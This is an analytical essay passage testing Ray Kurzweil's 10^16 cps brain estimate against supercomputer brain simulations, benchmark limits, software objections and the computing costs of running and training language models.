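The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power now installed is equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years. Kurzweil's eight years are therefore close for the AI computing power added worldwide, as long as spending keeps rising this fast, but much too short for the computing power a dollar buys.

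## Whether a computer at 10^16 equals a brain

K's Linpack score in 2011 matched Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's raw speed. This does not establish that K could have simulated a brain or been as intelligent as a person. Kurzweil believed that 10^16 cps was enough for a functional simulation of a brain, but that human-level intelligence would also require software that nobody had yet written.

Equal raw speed means little by itself. A person solving Linpack's equations by hand would manage less than one operation a second, so K was faster at that task by at least sixteen orders of magnitude. A more useful test is how well a computer can do what the brain does.

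### Brain simulations on supercomputers

In 2013, a team from Japan and Germany used 82,944 of the K computer's processors to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), this was about 1 percent of the brain's network, and K needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. The team connected the neurons at random because it was testing the software and the machine, not studying the brain.

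K therefore fell short of simulating a whole brain in real time by a factor of about 240,000:

100 (for the missing 99 percent) × 2,400 (for the slowdown) = 240,000

If the work grows in proportion to the network, simulating the whole brain in real time needs a machine of about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 240,000 times K's speed. Kurzweil allowed a factor of only 1,000 between a functional simulation at 10^16 and a neuron-level one at 10^19. RIKEN's figure of 1 percent implies that the brain has about 10^15 synapses, but Kurzweil assumed 10^14. By his count, K simulated a tenth of the brain's connections and fell short by a factor of about 23,000, still far more than the 1,000 he allowed.

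IBM had simulated a much larger but simpler network on Sequoia the year before. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, running 1,542 times slower than real time. The synapse count is within the range of published estimates for the human brain. But the neurons followed an IBM chip design and had only about 260 synapses each, and the researchers stress that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of the brain. Even this network would have needed about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s to run in real time, judging by Sequoia's Linpack speed.

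More recent work has mostly focused on smaller, more realistic models. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, K's successor. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Each neuron is modeled as a branching tree of compartments that affect one another electrically. The simulation runs about 32 times slower than real time, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

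Fugaku performs more than 4 × 10^17 operations per second, forty times Kurzweil's figure for a human brain, but it could not simulate a mouse's cortex in real time at this level of detail. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons as the model. Multiplying Fugaku's speed by that ratio and by the slowdown gives roughly 10^23 FLOP/s, about ten times what Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for modelling the electrical behaviour inside each neuron.

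Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain now look technically feasible. He added that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

Other researchers are using graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues ran a network of 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. They also simulated patches from 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, about 15 times slower than real time. They expect JUPITER, a European exascale computer in Jülich, to have room for 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in the human cortex.

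This last figure is a projection. To estimate how much memory very large networks need, the team had a few processors each build their share of a network without building the rest. The test can determine whether the network would fit in memory but not how fast it would run. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes a full simulation on JUPITER as still planned.

| Computer | Network | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time |
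|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2012 | IBM chip design | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 |
| K, 2013 | Random connections | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | about 2,400 |
| 32 GPUs, 2025 | Parts of macaque cortex | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | about 15 |
| Fugaku, 2025 | Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | almost 10 million | 26 billion | about 32 |

In 2013, Markus Diesmann, who led the K simulation and also works on the JUPITER project, predicted that exascale computers would be able to simulate the brain's whole network at the level of neurons and synapses, because K could represent 1 percent of it. He hoped to have such computers within a decade. Frontier reached an exaflop/s in 2022, but the JUPITER projection in 2025 covered only the cortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons.

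### Why Linpack is a poor guide

K spent very little of those 40 minutes on arithmetic. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, describe the K run in detail and give slightly higher final figures: 1.86 billion neurons, 11.1 trillion synapses and 2,482 seconds of computing for each simulated second. Updating one neuron takes about ten floating-point operations, and the program updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second:

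1.86 × 10^9 neurons × 10 operations × 10^4 updates per second = 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP per simulated second

At its Linpack speed, K could do this in a fiftieth of a second.

Most of the work in a brain simulation is delivering signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, the computer has to find each of its thousands of synapses, which are scattered across the machine's memory, and do a little arithmetic on each one. The processors spend most of their time waiting for data. They wait much less when running the Linpack benchmark, because a processor can fetch a block of numbers and use each one many times before it needs the next block.

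Communication between processors adds to the problem. K's software sent every signal to all of the roughly 660,000 processor cores in use, although each neuron sent signals to only about 6,000 synapses. At least 99 percent of the cores therefore received each signal without needing it. Golosio and colleagues still consider communication between parts of the machine the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

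Kunkel and colleagues also found that the program ran faster when they stored the synapses more compactly, even though it did the same calculations on the same network. They conclude that counting floating-point operations is of limited use for judging such simulations.

The same arithmetic for a whole brain, with 10^11 neurons, ten operations per update and 10^4 updates per second, gives 10^16 FLOP/s, exactly Kurzweil's figure. This is a coincidence, since he reached it by a different method and these model neurons are very simple. But it means that even if 10^16 FLOP/s is the right amount of arithmetic, a computer with that Linpack score could still be thousands of times too slow.

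Memory limited the size of the K simulation. The network used about a petabyte of memory, with 24 bytes for each synapse between two excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire). At that rate, 10^15 synapses would need 24 petabytes, about eighteen times as much as K had.

K had far more memory than a brain by Kurzweil's functional estimate, which put human memory at 10^13 bits, or a little over a terabyte. Blue Gene/L was already due to have about a hundred times that in 2005. But K had only about a hundredth of his neuron-level estimate of 10^18 bits, or 125 petabytes.

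AI Impacts also compares computers with the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is closer to a measure of signal delivery, and K does better on it. In 2015 K scored 3.9 × 10^13 TEPS on Graph500, which ranks computers by TEPS. That score is within AI Impacts' range for the brain. In the 2013 simulation, K delivered only about 2 × 10^10 signals per second of computing time. The benchmark is easier, because a simulation must also deliver each signal at the right moment and adjust the synapses during learning. Still, the roughly 2,000-fold gap suggests that better software could have removed a good part of K's shortfall.

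### The case for functional simulation

Kurzweil would answer that a functional simulation needs far less computing and that none of these projects attempted one. Nobody has built a functional simulation of a whole brain, so the K computer's slow simulation of a random network doesn't refute his estimate of 10^16.

One experiment comes close to testing part of the estimate. Kurzweil got the highest of his three region-based estimates, 10^15 cps, from the University of Texas simulation of the cerebellum. He uses it to estimate the computing power needed for a functional simulation, but it modeled individual neurons, more than 10,000 of them, with 300,000 synapses. The researchers tested it on a standard learning task in which an animal hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye and learns to close the eyelid at the tone alone. After some tuning, the simulation learned and unlearned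 the response much as animals and people do.

*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a simulation of 68 billion neurons, about as many as a human cerebellum has. At Kurzweil's rate of 10^4 cps per neuron, running it in real time should take 6.8 × 10^14 cps. K's processors had a combined peak of 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the simulation should have run about 17 times faster than real time. It ran 578 times slower than real time, or nearly 10,000 times slower than Kurzweil's rate implies.

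That is a poor result for the estimate, especially since the cerebellum is an easy region to simulate. Most of its connections are short, so the software divided the tissue into tiles that exchanged signals only with their neighbours. The model also left out learning. Some of the discrepancy must come from differences in software and in how finely the two models divide time, so it would be wrong to multiply Kurzweil's whole-brain figure by 10,000. But he assumed that the computing power needed per neuron in a small simulation would stay the same in a network millions of times larger, which was not the case on K.

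The experiment also offers some support for Kurzweil's general argument. Yamaura and colleagues tested their model on a reflex that turns the eyes to follow a moving scene, which keeps the image from blurring. A phone steadies its camera image with a tiny fraction of the K computer's power. Engineers can take that shortcut because they know what the reflex is for, but they don't know the purpose of much of the cerebellum's other work, such as its part in language.

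Speed also matters for learning. Kunkel and colleagues point out that synapses change over minutes to hours, and that K would need between 100 and 10,000 hours to simulate those changes. Simulating one day of brain activity would take nearly seven years. At that pace, a simulated brain that had to learn like a child would be useless, even if it were accurate.

### The software objection

In August 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's claim that scientists would soon reverse engineer the brain. Myers was responding to a press report of a talk, and the report gave the date as 2020. Kurzweil replied that he had said 2030. They also disagreed about more than the date. The neurologist Steven Novella quotes Kurzweil's reply and assesses both sides in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010).

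Kurzweil's argument was about how much information the brain's design contains. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that it compresses to about 50 million. He reasoned that this limits the complexity of the brain before it interacts with its environment. He also pointed to repetition in the brain itself, where the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times and the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times.

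Myers objected that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design in this sense, because the brain emerges from proteins and cells interacting as it develops. Novella largely agrees and adds that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. For instance, the visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself. The modules also aren't simple copies, since each has its own connections to other regions and to the body. Novella thinks the modules of the primary visual cortex may be as regular as Kurzweil suggests, but expects the regions for abstract thought to be much harder to understand.

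Both men agreed that nobody could work out the brain's design by reading the genome. Kurzweil was therefore arguing only that the design is simpler than it looks, which would not show that it is easy to find. His argument neither supports nor undermines the 10^16 figure, because a short program can take an enormous amount of computing to run.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a broader objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They argued that faster hardware is not enough without software to match, and that writing such software would take either a detailed scientific understanding of the brain or a way to create intelligence from scratch. They expected understanding to come slowly because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further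 progress, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They also thought existing AI systems were too brittle to offer a shortcut.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen and Greaves had overstated the brain's complexity, and he repeated the points about the genome and the repeated modules. He also cited Watson, the IBM system that had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Watson drew its knowledge from 200 million pages of text, so its engineers did not have to enter every fact by hand.

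Watson turned out to be a better guide to later progress than the modules. In 2010 Novella cited speech recognition as a technology in which each gain in accuracy was harder than the last. Within a few years, neural networks trained on recorded speech made it good enough for everyday use, without anyone first having to work out how the auditory cortex recognises words.

### What later AI shows

Today's most capable AI systems came from training neural networks on huge amounts of data. Their artificial neurons are only loosely inspired by real ones, and no part of a language model copies a brain region. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Allen and Greaves were right that reverse engineering the brain would not supply the software quickly, but they underestimated training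 neural networks on data.

These systems need little computing power to run. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. It uses 32 billion of them for each token, with about two operations per parameter, which makes about 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token, or somewhat more when the text is long. At 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person speaks, that comes to 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about one three-thousandth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

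Training takes far more. It needs about six operations per active parameter per token, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 parameters × 1.55 × 10^13 tokens = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

A computer running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need about nine and a half years to do this, roughly the length of a childhood. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a larger model from the same year, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same computer about 1,600 years.

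The result for Kimi K2 is weak support for 10^16, because the answer depends on which model is chosen. It also depends on whether the comparison uses the computation for running the model or for training it, since a brain does both at once. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, and it has no body to control. Most of its arithmetic is less precise than Linpack's 64-bit operations.

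Like Watts's sound-locating software, a language model can only show how much computing is enough for a particular task. If a model writes a program as well as a person does while using 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, then 10^16 is more than enough for writing that program.
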